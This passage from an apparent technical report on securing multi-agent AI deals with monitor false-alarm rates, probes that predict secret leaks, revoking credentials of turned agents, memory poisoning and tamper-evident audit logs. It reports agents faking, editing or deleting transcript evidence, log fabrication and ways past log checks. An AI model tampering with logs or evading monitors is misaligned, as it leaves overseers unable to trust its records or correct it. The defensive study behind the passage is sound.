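The calculation also assumes that whoever commits the fraud would lose the future trade. A criminal who has hijacked the courier's agent has no stake in the courier firm's business and will steal whatever is available. The cap doesn't deter such an attacker, but it still limits the company's loss to E.

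### Why most alarms are false

Trust scores and monitors both depend on checks that sometimes raise false alarms. Even a good check produces mostly false alarms when bad messages are rare. Suppose 1 message in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor detects 95% of bad messages but also flags 1% of good ones. Out of 100,000 messages, it gives these results:

| | Bad messages | Good messages |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 999 |
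| No alarm | 5 | 98,901 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are right, or about 9%. In general, if p is the share of bad messages, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

dp / (dp + a(1−p)).

For half of the alarms to be right in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.1%.

Detectors can therefore look much better in tests than in everyday use. DynaTrust's tests had one attack for every five ordinary tasks. If 92.4% is its detection rate and 2.2% its false-alarm rate, about 89% of its alarms in those tests were correct. With 1 attack in 1,000 tasks, the same rates would make only about 4% of alarms correct.

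Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, studied the problem in a setting similar to the buying agent's. An operator gave an agent a secret and told it never to share it, and another agent kept asking for the secret for up to 20 rounds. The first agent sometimes gave in. Raghav trained a probe, a simple classifier, on that agent's internal activations (the numbers a model computes while processing text) to predict whether its next output would contain the secret.

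On new episodes with the model Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks, or 82%, before the agent wrote anything. It also flagged 5.5% of the model calls in episodes where the agent never gave in. Because leaks were rare, only 24% of all flags were correct. If the software had shut the agent down at the first flag, it would have interrupted 59% of the episodes in which the agent kept the secret throughout. With a stricter threshold, chosen to flag only about one in 20 of those episodes, the probe caught 10 of the 38 leaks.

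The probe gave almost no early warning, since it was hardly better than chance at predicting whether an agent would ever leak. A simple text classifier trained on the same examples was nearly as accurate as the probe. Companies that rent a model and can't see its activations could use the classifier instead, but both methods need labelled examples of leaks, which a company may not have.

A second check can make an alarm far more reliable if the two make different mistakes. In the example of 1 bad message in 1,000, two independent monitors of the same quality would both flag about 90% of the bad messages, and about 90% of their joint alarms would be correct. Raghav found no such gain from combining the probe with a second detector that read the same input. The best pair caught 9 of 38 leaks at the strict setting, one fewer than the probe alone. After an alarm about a delivery, phoning the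 customer is probably more useful than having a second model read the courier's message.

The right response also depends on the harm a false alarm would do. If a courier's agent sends 50 messages a day, a 1% false-alarm rate gives one false alarm every two days on average, which staff can easily review. A rule that cut off an agent at its first alarm would remove 39% of honest couriers on the first day.

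### Scoring the agent or checking each request

Because single alarms are so unreliable, there is a good case for tracking each agent's alarms over time. Suppose a turned agent lies in 10% of its messages, and a monitor catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest messages. Over 100 messages, the turned agent would trigger about ten alarms and an honest one about one. If alarms are independent, investigating every agent with five or more would catch 98% of such turned agents and only 0.3% of honest ones. Even if only 1 agent in 100 had turned, about three-quarters of the investigations would be of turned agents.

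An agent's record can't help catch its first lie, which may be its only one. Catching that lie requires a check on each request that ignores the sender's history. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for group discussions, called STAR. After each round, a language model labels every agent's sentences true or false, gives a confidence value for each label, and corrects the sentences it labelled false. An agent's suspicion score for the round is the sum of the confidence values for its sentences labelled false. If the score is too high, the other agents receive a corrected version of the message, and the agent loses its vote.

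In some tests, several malicious agents coordinated their arguments. Each read what its allies had written and either supported it or tried a new argument. STAR raised the share of correct final answers by an average of 37 percentage points across three sets of questions, three models, and attacks with and without coordination. But with GPT-5 Nano on logic questions, a rival defence that isolated whole agents did better against a coordinated attack, reaching 52% compared with STAR's 41%.

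Two features of STAR limit its use for the company. Because the suspicion score is a sum, an honest agent that writes 20 sentences has more chances to be falsely accused than a lying agent that writes one. The checking model also needs to have the correct information or be able to work it out. It may be able to check the answer to an exam question, but it can't check whether two pallets reached a customer in the next city.

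Zero-Trust completed far fewer ordinary tasks in DynaTrust's results, but this is weak evidence for relying on records instead of checks, because Zero-Trust removed an agent after one failed check. The company can check every request and refuse only those that fail, so a mistaken check does much less harm. Comparing a bill with its quote takes almost no time, so it is worth doing even when an agent has a good record.

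Records are more useful for deciding which deliveries should get laborious checks, such as phoning the customer to ask whether the pallets arrived. The company could phone after every delivery by a courier with several recent alarms, and after a random one in ten deliveries by everyone else. If a courier with a perfect record then invented 25 deliveries, there would be about a 7% chance that the company phoned about none of them (0.9^25). If the company rewarded that record by phoning after only 1 delivery in 100, the chance would be 78%.

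## Cutting off a turned agent

Suppose the company phones its customers, finds that three deliveries in one week never took place, and decides to cut off the courier's agent. The agent still holds valid payment tokens and the webhook secret, one of its invoices is in the payment queue, and two real pallets are on the courier's van. Revocation means withdrawing authority before it expires. It takes full effect only when every program that accepted the authority rejects it.

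### Who may order a revocation

At common law, a principal ends an agency relationship by revoking the agent's authority, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains. The courier's agent acts for the courier firm, so only that firm can switch it off. The company can withdraw what it granted, such as payment tokens and webhook access, and tell its own agents to stop dealing with the courier.

Access-control systems usually follow a similar rule. According to *Application of Public Ledgers to Revocation in Distributed Access Control* (2016), only the issuer of a certificate can normally revoke it, though a certificate can instead name a separate revocation key. Such a key would suit the company's night staff, because it would let them withdraw rights but not create them.

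Whoever orders the revocation must also choose what to revoke. *Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)* (2026) distinguishes between retiring an issuer's key, revoking one token and revoking a delegation link that later tokens depend on. The company should revoke the courier's tokens and the delegation link to the courier. Retiring the secret key it uses to issue payment tokens would also cancel every other supplier's tokens.

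Deciding to cut off an agent can take longer than the technical steps. If staff spend two hours phoning customers and finding a manager, an agent that makes 5 calls a second can make 36,000 calls. The company can shorten the delay by letting anyone on duty order a temporary freeze, while only a manager can make the removal permanent.

### The exposure bound

Many programs check a token's signature and expiry time but never ask whether the issuer has withdrawn it. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, gives a simple bound on what an agent can do with such a token after its revocation:

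unauthorised operations ≤ rate × TTL.

Suppose the company replaces its fixed webhook secret with access tokens with a time to live (TTL) of 300 seconds. In the worst case, the company revokes a token just after issuing it, and the courier's agent, at 5 calls a second, can still make 5 × 300 = 1,500 calls before the token expires. If the company revokes the token at a random moment in its life, 150 seconds remain on average, which allows 750 calls.

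Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, argues that these lifetimes suited people better than agents. In one minute, a person making one request a second can make 60 requests, while an agent making 100 a second can make 6,000.

The company can reduce either factor. The earlier token bucket, with b = 20 and r = 1 per second, accepts at most 320 requests in 300 seconds, however fast the agent sends them. If the company also sets the TTL to 10 seconds, the bucket accepts at most 30.

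The bound counts operations, not losses. Staff might correct 1,500 false status updates in an afternoon, but a single false payment could cost €10,000.

### How a revocation reaches the programs that check

Short-lived tokens let an issuer cut off an agent without sending those programs a message. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests tokens that last about five minutes, which the issuer can refuse to renew. *SoK* (2024), a study of digital identity systems, points out that shorter lifetimes mean more work for the issuer. A thousand agents need 200 renewals a minute with five-minute tokens and 6,000 with ten-second tokens.

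A revocation list names the credentials that an issuer has withdrawn. It can be out of date, and *zk-X509* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this in a system where certificate holders supply the list. The attacker presents an older copy that is still formally valid but doesn't yet include their own revoked certificate. This works for up to 24 hours with most certificate issuers and up to 72 hours with some Korean ones.

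With an online check, the program queries the issuer about the token before accepting a call. This delays every call, which *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens* describes as acceptable in most cases. With a pushed notice, the issuer sends notice of a revocation to every program that might accept the token.

A heartbeat is a regular signal that keeps a credential valid, so the credential lapses when the signal stops. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) notes that this limits how long an agent keeps its authority after its controller is lost. A use limit makes an agent renew its credential after n operations, so the agent can perform at most n operations after a revocation, however fast it works.

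The table compares these methods for an agent that makes 5 calls a second. The times and limits in brackets are illustrative.

| Method | Most calls after revocation | Load | If the network fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived token (300 seconds) | 1,500 | One renewal per agent every 300 seconds | All agents lose access within 300 seconds |
| Revocation list (24 hours) | 432,000 | One download per checking program a day | Programs use the old list until it expires |
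| Online check on every call | Only calls already past the check | One query per call | Programs must refuse every agent or accept unchecked tokens |
| Pushed notice (arrives in 2 seconds) | 10 | One message per checking program for each revocation | Programs that miss the notice go on accepting the token |
| Heartbeat (30 seconds) | 150 | One signal per agent every 30 seconds | All agents lose access within 30 seconds |
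| Use limit (50 calls) | 50 | One renewal every 50 calls | Agents can finish their remaining calls |

Parakhin simulated four of these methods in three scenarios. The simulation ran in time steps, with checks at fixed intervals rather than on every call. The table shows the average number of unauthorised operations over ten runs.

| Scenario | Pushed notice | Expiring token | Check at intervals | Use limit |
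|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sales agent, 100 operations per step | 500 | 6,000 | 2,400 | 50 |
| Ten banking agents with chained delegations | 14.9 | 29.9 | 35.3 | 32.3 |
| Five agents, automatic revocation after a burst of activity | 108.0 | 2,950.8 | 10.8 | 16.0 |

The 120-fold gap between 6,000 and 50 operations, which Parakhin emphasises, follows directly from the settings. The sales agent worked at a constant rate, its token lasted 60 steps, and its use limit was 50. A token that lasted half a step would also have allowed 50 operations. In the burst scenario, the token lasted 3,000 steps and the simulation only 300, so the token could not expire before the simulation ended. The expiring token did well in the banking scenario because the revocation happened to come only 20 steps before the token expired.

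No method was best in all three scenarios. Frequent checks beat pushed notices in the burst scenario because an agent often reached its next check before the notice arrived. Pushed notices did better in the other two scenarios, where checks were less frequent.

A use limit protects the company only if the company's software keeps the count, since a turned agent can ignore its own counter. The agent could also save its remaining calls for months unless the credential expires after a set time. Parakhin acknowledges that such an agent could choose the most harmful operations within its limit. A lower limit n requires more frequent renewals, with 2% of operations needing one when n is 50 and 10% when n is 10.

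The company's choice is easy for payments, because the same program issues and checks the tokens and can look up each one in its own database before paying. Suppose, though, that the warehouse's landlord runs a gate that admits vans with a digital pass from the company. The company could issue passes that last an hour and also send the gate a notice when it revokes one. The notice usually stops the courier within seconds, and if it gets lost, the pass still expires within the hour.

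### When an agent has two parents

Revoking an agent's authority should also stop the agents that depend on that authority. This is simple for the payment tokens, because every narrowed copy carries the same identifier, so the payment software can refuse them all. It is harder when several organisations check tokens that agents have narrowed and passed on by themselves. Parakhin cites the OpenID Foundation's view that this problem is "largely unsolved". Checking each link online helps, but takes longer as the chain grows.

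Withdrawing everything below a revoked agent can also remove too much. Suppose the company authorises two couriers to ship goods abroad. Both delegate their customs forms to the same customs agent, which delegates some of its work to a translation agent:

```text
company → courier 1 → customs agent → translation agent
company → courier 2 → customs agent
```

If courier 1's agent turns adversarial and the company removes every agent below it, the customs and translation agents stop too, and courier 2's parcels get stuck at the border.

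Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose that an agent should keep its authority as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from a trusted starting point, here the company. Let G be the graph of all delegations and reach(G) the set of agents that such a path reaches. Withdrawing the delegation e then removes exactly the agents in

reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}).

Before the revocation, the company's authority reaches both couriers, the customs agent and the translation agent. Removing the link to courier 1 takes authority away from that courier only.

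The opposite mistake is to remove too few rights. If courier 1 has hired a subcontractor whose agent has no other source of authority, that agent should lose its rights as well. A company that follows only the delegations in its own records will miss that agent. In VERA, organisations sign each delegation and revocation so another organisation can check the result without asking a central server.

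Software can miss agents when it works out several simultaneous revocations separately and combines the results. If the company cuts off both couriers, the customs agent should lose its authority. But removing either link alone leaves the other path open, so the software will leave the customs agent active. In tests on random graphs, this method left at least one agent active that should have been cut off in about 21% of 39,991 batches.

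Liu and colleagues also tested VERA on 25 workflow cases in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, running each 20 times. In 320 revocations where an agent had another valid parent, removing everything below the revoked link wrongly cut off that agent every time, whereas VERA never did. Following only one organisation's records missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority extended to another organisation.

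These perfect scores mostly follow from the definitions, and the researchers designed the workflows themselves. The survey of 28 public LangGraph applications is better evidence that the problem occurs in practice. Of the 47 graphs extracted from their code, 31 had a component with more than one parent.

VERA's rule applies only where one valid parent is enough. If the contract requires both couriers to approve the customs agent, losing either approval should end its authority. VERA doesn't deliver the revocations, so Liu and colleagues suggest adding the delivery delay to the TTL in the exposure bound. Even if the customs agent keeps its authority, it may not be safe, because courier 1's agent could have sent it hostile text before the company acted.

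### Work already in the queue

Suppose the payment software accepts the courier's token at 14:31 and queues a €180 transfer for the evening. The company revokes the token at 14:35. The transfer can still go out, because the software won't check the token again.

Cancelling a turned agent's task may not stop the work. Zhu and Wang point out that in both MCP and A2A, cancellation is a request and doesn't prove that the work has stopped. In their example, a controller receives a successful reply to its cancellation request, revokes the token and confirms that the local process has ended. A remote worker still completes the action because a message was already in a queue.

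They propose giving each source of authority a version number, called an epoch. The company could assign epoch 7 to its relationship with the courier and store that number with every token, message and queued job. To cut the courier off, the company would move to epoch 8 and stop issuing anything under epoch 7. It would then add a rule, called a fence, to the program that sends transfers to the bank, so that the program refuses every job from epoch 7.

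The company also has to account for any transfer that went out before the fence was in place, and match every message sent with a record of its arrival or rejection. Checking that the queues are empty isn't enough, because a message may be in transit between them. If courier 2 takes over a parcel, the company can move the customs job to courier 2's authority, but only with a new approval, because changing just the epoch number on the job would leave the old authority in effect.

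The protocol then gives one of three results. "Quiescent" means the old authority can no longer cause a new action at any registered exit. "Not quiescent" means some work remains, and "indeterminate" means evidence is missing. The protocol never counts a missing answer as success, even after a timeout.

In local tests, a late action got through in both cases that used cancellation alone and in the one case that changed the epoch without a fence. The fence stopped the action in all four cases that used it, including one after a restart and one where a process was using outdated records. All 17 cases in the full set had the expected result, but the researchers wrote the cases themselves and used no outside services.

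The guarantee also depends on every route to the bank passing through the fence. The company can arrange this for its own payments, but it can't set up a fence inside the courier firm. If the firm gives it no reliable evidence, the company can't determine the state of the courier's queue.

### Restricting an agent's neighbours

The two pallets still have to reach the customer, so the company shouldn't block every message from the courier's agent. It could accept reports of the van's position and the drop-off, with a person reading each one, but refuse new bookings, payments and requests for customer data.

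Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, describe a way to impose such restrictions while an agent's credentials remain valid. They distinguish the authority an agent originally received, D, from the authority it can currently use, E:

E = D ∩ C ∩ K.

C contains the operations allowed by the current mode of that branch of work, which can be normal, restricted or "jail". K contains the operations that policy allows given the latest reports about the agent and the relevant agents above it in the chain. Because E is an intersection, a change of mode can remove or restore rights but can't add any beyond D.

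Restrictions can extend to the agents on either side of a suspect agent. If the courier's agent comes under suspicion, the company can stop the buying agent from requesting payments for that courier's deliveries but let it keep working with other couriers. The company can also stop the customs agent from submitting forms for that courier until somebody has checked the customs agent's recent work. Neither restriction means that the buying agent or the customs agent has turned adversarial.

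If a required report is missing or too old, Agent-ZTA refuses the operation by default. This is safer than allowing it, but anyone who can block the reports can also stop legitimate work. The restrictions don't interrupt operations already in progress, and jail mode isolates a program only if that program runs in a real sandbox. Khan and Syed work through examples on paper and run no experiments, so they provide no evidence of how much damage the restrictions would prevent or how much legitimate work they would interrupt.

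### False accusations

If a freeze is easy to order, a rival courier may try to trigger one. Its agent could accuse an honest courier's agent of lying, or accomplices could book deliveries and claim the parcels never came. The rival could also plant hostile text in an order to make the honest agent actually misbehave. An agent that has turned adversarial might accuse whichever agent is likely to expose it.

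Signatures prevent an outsider from issuing a revocation. Liu and colleagues' software rejected all 500 test revocations signed by someone without the right to order them. A rival can still give false evidence to the people who do have that right. If software revokes access automatically when a trust score falls too low, anyone who can lower the score can get an agent removed. If bad acts lower the score sharply, a few false reports may be enough.

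The company should therefore look for evidence that the accuser couldn't have produced, such as signed collection notes from its own warehouse. Phoning the customers who complained won't expose accomplices, so the company should also phone customers who didn't. A language model's verdict is too weak to justify removing an agent, since the model may wrongly flag an honest one, as happened in Ju and colleagues' debates.

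A temporary freeze needs less evidence because it does less harm. Suppose using another courier for a day costs an extra €60, and the suspected agent could steal €600 in that time. Freezing it is cheaper if the chance that it has turned adversarial is above 10% (60 ÷ 600).

The freeze should end automatically unless a person finds independent evidence, and repeated accusations from the same source shouldn't extend it. Otherwise, a rival could keep an honest courier out of work with one message a day. Before making a removal permanent, the company should tell the courier firm which deliveries are in dispute and let it respond.

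### Secrets and memory

Once the company has cut the agent off, it should replace every secret the two shared, including the webhook secret, the login that the buying agent used with the courier, and any gate codes at the warehouse. If it replaces them before the cut-off, it may send the new ones to the agent it is trying to exclude. Customers may also have put door codes in their delivery notes. The company can't change those, so it has to tell the customers.

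The buying agent's memory may contain false facts from the courier's agent, such as a new account number. Starting a new conversation isn't enough, as Li and colleagues showed with their delayed attacks. If the company has tagged each memory entry with its source, it can delete those that came from the courier's agent. It also has to delete any summaries and procedures that the buying agent wrote using those entries.

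Without tags, the company can restore a copy of the memory from before the agent turned adversarial. It may not know when that was, so the safest choice is a copy from before the earliest delivery it can't confirm. It can then add back later facts from the order database. It should keep the deleted entries as evidence, where no agent can read them.

### Replacing an agent and undoing its actions

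If the buying agent has followed hostile instructions, the company may need to replace it with a clean copy. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how replacement can accidentally multiply authority. As with copied tokens, two successors that each inherit the full budget can together spend twice that amount. If the software starts the new agent before blocking the old one, a crash between the two steps leaves both able to act.

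They propose blocking the old agent and activating its successor in one indivisible step, and giving the successor only the remaining budget. If the company reinstalls an older version of an agent, that copy gets a new identity and new permissions, but the money already spent is not restored to its budget. Their software made the expected decision in all 32 test cases and passed 16 simulated crashes, though these were again the researchers' own tests.

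Zhu and Wang's revocation paper treats compensation, which means undoing an agent's actions, as a separate process that needs its own approval. The company might reclaim three false payments of €180 each by deducting €540 from the courier's next legitimate bill. It should check each delivery first, because reversing all 25 payments from that month would also take back money for work the courier had done. The software must also record each reversal so that a restart doesn't deduct the same €180 twice.

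### Conditions for readmission

The courier firm has to show different things before its agent can return, depending on why the agent turned adversarial. After a hijacking, the firm should find the hostile text, remove it from the agent's memory and close the route it came in by. After a bad update, the firm can go back to the earlier version. If other agents influenced the agent's conduct, the firm should change its connections to them, not just restart it. If the firm itself planned the fraud, no technical repair will help.

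The company should issue new credentials and leave the old ones revoked, even if the agent's code is identical to a version the company once trusted. It could start the agent on small payments and phone the customer after every delivery. A clean trial with €180 bills is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a €10,000 bill.

The courier firm may also expect less future business after the incident, so the company should lower its cap on unchecked bills or check deliveries more often.

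### What revocation can't recall

As Parakhin notes, an agent that has read 50 records still has their contents after it loses its credentials. The company can use its log of what it sent to warn the affected customers. A contract may oblige the firm running the agent to delete the data, but the company can't confirm that no copies remain.

The company also can't undo an act that has already taken effect, although it can sometimes compensate for it. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the legal document that revokes an agent's authority determines the status of its earlier acts and of anything it attempts afterwards. A contract could therefore keep bookings made before the revocation valid and reject invoices for new work after it. If the courier firm's agent had sent two pallets to the wrong city, the contract could also make the firm pay, but someone would still have to retrieve the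 pallets.

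## Reconstructing what happened from audit logs

The company wants the courier firm to return €540 for the three deliveries that never took place. The courier firm says its agent never reported those deliveries, and that the company's own software must have generated the false reports. An audit log is a record of messages and actions that others can check later. It could settle this dispute, but only if the company couldn't have rewritten it after the dispute began.

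### What an entry has to record

For each action, the log should answer five questions. The table shows the answers for one of the three false deliveries, task T-4502.

| Question | Entry for the payment |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | The buying agent, after a report from the courier's agent |
| Under whose authority? | A payment token from the booking software, with a limit of €200 |
| With what input? | The delivery report, the invoice and the quote |
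| What did the agent do? | The payment agent sent €180 to the account on file |
| What followed? | The bank confirmed the transfer |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) divides this information into eight fields: the action the model proposed, the verdicts of any automatic rules, any human approval, the action the software carried out, its effects, the material the agent had read, the software versions, and the agent and authority behind the request. Recording the proposed action separately from the executed one would help expose tool-call smuggling, in which the log named only the cancellation that the checking program had approved.

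Named fields also make a log easier to search. In a test with a planted failure, a keyword search of a plain log for the rule check on a destructive command returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search of the named field returned only that match. A better text search would have returned fewer wrong matches.

### Chaining the entries together

A hash function H turns any text into a short code, here 32 bytes long, and nobody can feasibly find two different texts with the same code. The software puts each entry in canonical form before hashing it.

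Let e_i be entry number i and h_0 a fixed starting value. With each new entry, the software stores

```text
h_i = H(h_(i-1), e_i)
```

Writing out the third hash shows what it depends on:

```text
h_3 = H(h_2, e_3)
    = H(H(h_1, e_2), e_3)
    = H(H(H(h_0, e_1), e_2), e_3)
```

The hash h_3 depends on all three entries, and in general h_n depends on every entry from 1 to n. Suppose somebody changes e_2. The hash of the new entry no longer matches the stored h_2. If they replace h_2 as well, the stored h_3 is wrong, because the software computed it from the old h_2. To hide the change, they have to replace every hash from h_2 to the end of the log.

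The company, or anyone else who controls the log, can change an entry and recompute the hash chain from that point onwards, because the hash function H needs no secret key. This takes under a minute for a million entries, and the rewritten log then passes every check.

Somebody outside the company therefore has to hold a recent hash. If the company sends the latest hash, h_n, to its auditor every evening, changing any entry logged before then will produce a different h_n that doesn't match the auditor's copy. The company can still rewrite entries logged since it last sent a hash, so sending hashes more often reduces how much it can change undetected.

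A single auditor might collude with the company. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) instead has a group of witnesses sign each statement together. Ideally, the witnesses also run quick automatic checks on each statement before signing it, and publish what they have signed. Published hashes also make it harder for the company to keep two internally consistent logs and show one to the courier firm and the other to its insurer, because only one log could match the published hash.

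### Proving that one entry is in the log

The courier firm may ask for proof that a message is in the log, but the company doesn't want to reveal its dealings with rival couriers. A plain hash chain is awkward for this because someone who holds only the last hash can check an old entry only by working through every later one. In a log of 1,048,576 entries, that means about half a million on average.

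A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries, then hashing the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. With four entries, the tree looks like this:

```text
a = H(e_1)    b = H(e_2)    c = H(e_3)    d = H(e_4)

ab = H(a, b)          cd = H(c, d)

root = H(ab, cd)
```

To prove that e_3 is in the log, the company hands over e_3, d and ab. The courier firm computes c from e_3, then cd from c and d, then the root from ab and cd. If the result matches the root that the auditor holds, e_3 was in the log. The firm cannot read the other entries from d and ab.

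The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. A proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries therefore needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Zhang built a log of this kind for agents on personal computers in *Right to History* (2026). At 10,000 entries, its proofs took 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, because 10,000 lies between 2^13 and 2^14.

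These proofs can't show that a message is absent from the log. If the courier firm claims it sent a warning about a locked gate, the company would have to open the entire log to show the warning isn't there, and even then the company might have received it without logging it.

### Receipts signed by both sides

The courier firm says the company invented the delivery reports, and the company can't disprove this with the webhook secret. The company can use the secret to check that a report came from the courier's agent, but it could also have used the secret to write the report itself. The company needs the courier's signature on each report.

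PeerReview, a 2007 system for networks whose members don't trust each other, collects signatures from both the sender and the receiver of a message. According to *CFT-Forensics* (2023), the sender signs its message together with the latest hash of its own log, and the receiver replies with its own latest hash and signature. Each side then logs a copy of the message.

The signed hash commits the courier firm to its history. If the firm later produces a log without the delivery report, that log won't match the hash it signed, and a court can confirm this without trusting the company. The receipts also protect an honest courier, because if its agent did warn the company about the gate, the courier holds the company's signed receipt for the warning.

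In *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007), each member has other members as witnesses, which fetch its log and feed the recorded inputs into a reference copy of the software. If the copy's output differs from the recorded output, the log is proof of misbehaviour, and PeerReview marks the member as "exposed". A member that fails to acknowledge a message is only "suspected", because a slow network looks the same as a refusal to answer. The suspicion ends once the member acknowledges the message.

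With these rules, misbehaviour that affects an honest member eventually leads to proof against the culprit, and no honest member exposes another honest member. *TNIC* (2025) notes that each group of a member and its witnesses must contain at least one honest party. Guaranteed detection also limits PeerReview to a few hundred members, because its traffic grows with the square of their number. Accepting a small chance of missing misbehaviour makes it suitable for much larger networks.

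The replay works only if the same inputs always produce the same outputs. The company's parser and payment rules meet this condition, but a language model might not. The courier firm would also have to hand over its agent's log and software.

Replay also can't check facts about the outside world. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Replay can't detect a false delivery report either, so the company needs its customers' statements as well as the courier's signature to support its claim to the €540.

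### The cost of a tamper-evident log

Agent Flight Recorder combines a hash chain with Merkle trees. After every 100 entries in its main configuration, it builds a tree with root M_t and combines this with the previous batch:

```text
R_t = H(M_t, R_(t-1))
```

It then publishes R_t on a public blockchain, where neither firm can alter it. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions and checked which layers revealed the change.

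| Tampering | Chain only | Chain and trees | Chain, trees and published hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the final entry because each entry stored only the hash of the one before it. These percentages follow largely from the mathematics, so they mainly show that the software works as designed.

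The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain JSON. The slowest 1% of entries took about 30 milliseconds because the software also had to prepare a blockchain transaction. Both delays are negligible for an agent that waits seconds for its model to respond. Most of the workload was synthetic, but 38 events from real coding agents showed the same pattern.

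At assumed prices, publishing the hashes for 100,000 entries would cost $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a blockchain worthwhile when the parties haven't agreed on a neutral third party. The company and the courier firm have a contract, so they could name a timestamping service in it instead.

### A sound chain can contain a false record

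Agent Flight Recorder protects the entries it receives, but it doesn't guarantee that it receives every event. If an attacker takes over the computer, later entries may also be false when they are recorded. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) adds that a compromised logging program could replace the real message with a harmless one that has a valid hash.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks. In all of them, only the harness, the program that carries out the model's tool calls, wrote the log. The researchers added a hash chain to the log of one harness, aider, then made aider omit a model reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

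Logs can also miss events when nobody has tampered with them. When a model sent several tool calls at once, the unmodified SWE-agent harness rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but logged neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one other reason, replies were missing from the logs of 19 of 28 runs with one model, although nothing in those logs looked wrong.

Reading an audit log carefully isn't enough to establish what happened. Three language models correctly named the fault the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of runs, but were much worse at noticing when researchers had changed one item in the log.

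| Reader | Altered logs it called altered | Clean logs it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Dai and colleagues got much better results by adding a second log, written by a separate program that sat between the harness and the model. This program recorded everything that passed between them, every process the harness started and every file it changed. Ordinary code then compared the two logs. An item only in the second log was an omission by the harness, and an item only in the harness's log had been fabricated or changed.

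In 84 runs, with the rules fixed in advance, this method found 64 of 66 alterations. It flagged no clean log for invented or changed text, though in 15 of them it found calls that SWE-agent had dropped. An attacker who knew the rules got past them 35 times by repeating genuine sentences from the same log. After a one-line fix, the next 50 attempts all failed. The study covered only coding tasks of up to seven minutes. The method also requires that the harness cannot reach the second writer.

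A company can run its buying agent inside a program that logs the agent's actions, and use the bank's statement as a second record of payments. A transfer that appears on the statement but not in the log suggests that something bypassed the log. The company has no second record of what happens inside its courier firm.

The second log also has to be out of the agents' reach. Brömme reports that METR and Redwood Research found that some agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tried to fake, edit or delete evidence in their transcripts.

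Even a complete log shows only the reason an agent gave, which may not be the real one. Check Point's agent, for example, never mentioned the teammates who had influenced it. Agent Flight Recorder omits the model's written reasoning, partly because it varies between model versions and some providers may forbid customers to log it.

### Finding the step that caused the failure

A harmful payment may be the last of several hundred steps, and the mistake that caused it may have come much earlier. Researchers use two measures to test automated methods for finding that mistake. Agent accuracy is how often the method names the right agent. Step accuracy is how often it names the exact step, usually defined as the earliest error whose correction would have prevented the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a method can name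 the right agent but the wrong step, because an agent may act many times.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) has a language model map which steps used the results of earlier ones. The model then marks suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and where they led, and picks the decisive step. In one log, DeFA picked step 16, where an assistant misread a table of films that a browsing agent had correctly retrieved at step 12. The wrong answer appeared at step 19.

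The table compares its best results with the earliest ones on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) reports both.

| Method and test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Best early methods, Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| DeFA, Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA, 300 text runs from Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Some of the progress comes from better models. Deng and colleagues tested one of the early methods, a binary search through the log, using the model that produced DeFA's best results. The method found the right step in 31.5% of the Who&When runs.

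The higher scores on Who&When Pro probably reflect an easier test. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers inserted a single error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. The sample also included single-agent runs, where *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) calls attribution "nearly saturated". The Who&When figures are the better guide to disputes between several agents, and on that test the best method still misses the exact step almost half the time. The tests also assume that the log is accurate. The company can use an attribution tool to decide which entries to read first, but the tool's findings are too unreliable to justify withholding money.

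### When several agents share the responsibility

Both benchmarks allow for only one decisive error, but a failure can have several causes. Suppose the courier's agent and its subcontractor's agent both report the same pallets as delivered, and either report is enough to release the payment. If one report were removed, the payment would still be released, so a test that removes one message at a time would not identify either agent as a cause of the failure.

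Audita, Du and Chen's system, can represent shared causes. Each agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it acted on and states the effect it intends. The system first discards any message whose effect never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest set of messages X that would have prevented the outcome if they had been different, while a set W of other messages stays as it was. Every agent with a message in X gets a responsibility of

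```text
1 / (|X| + |W|)
```

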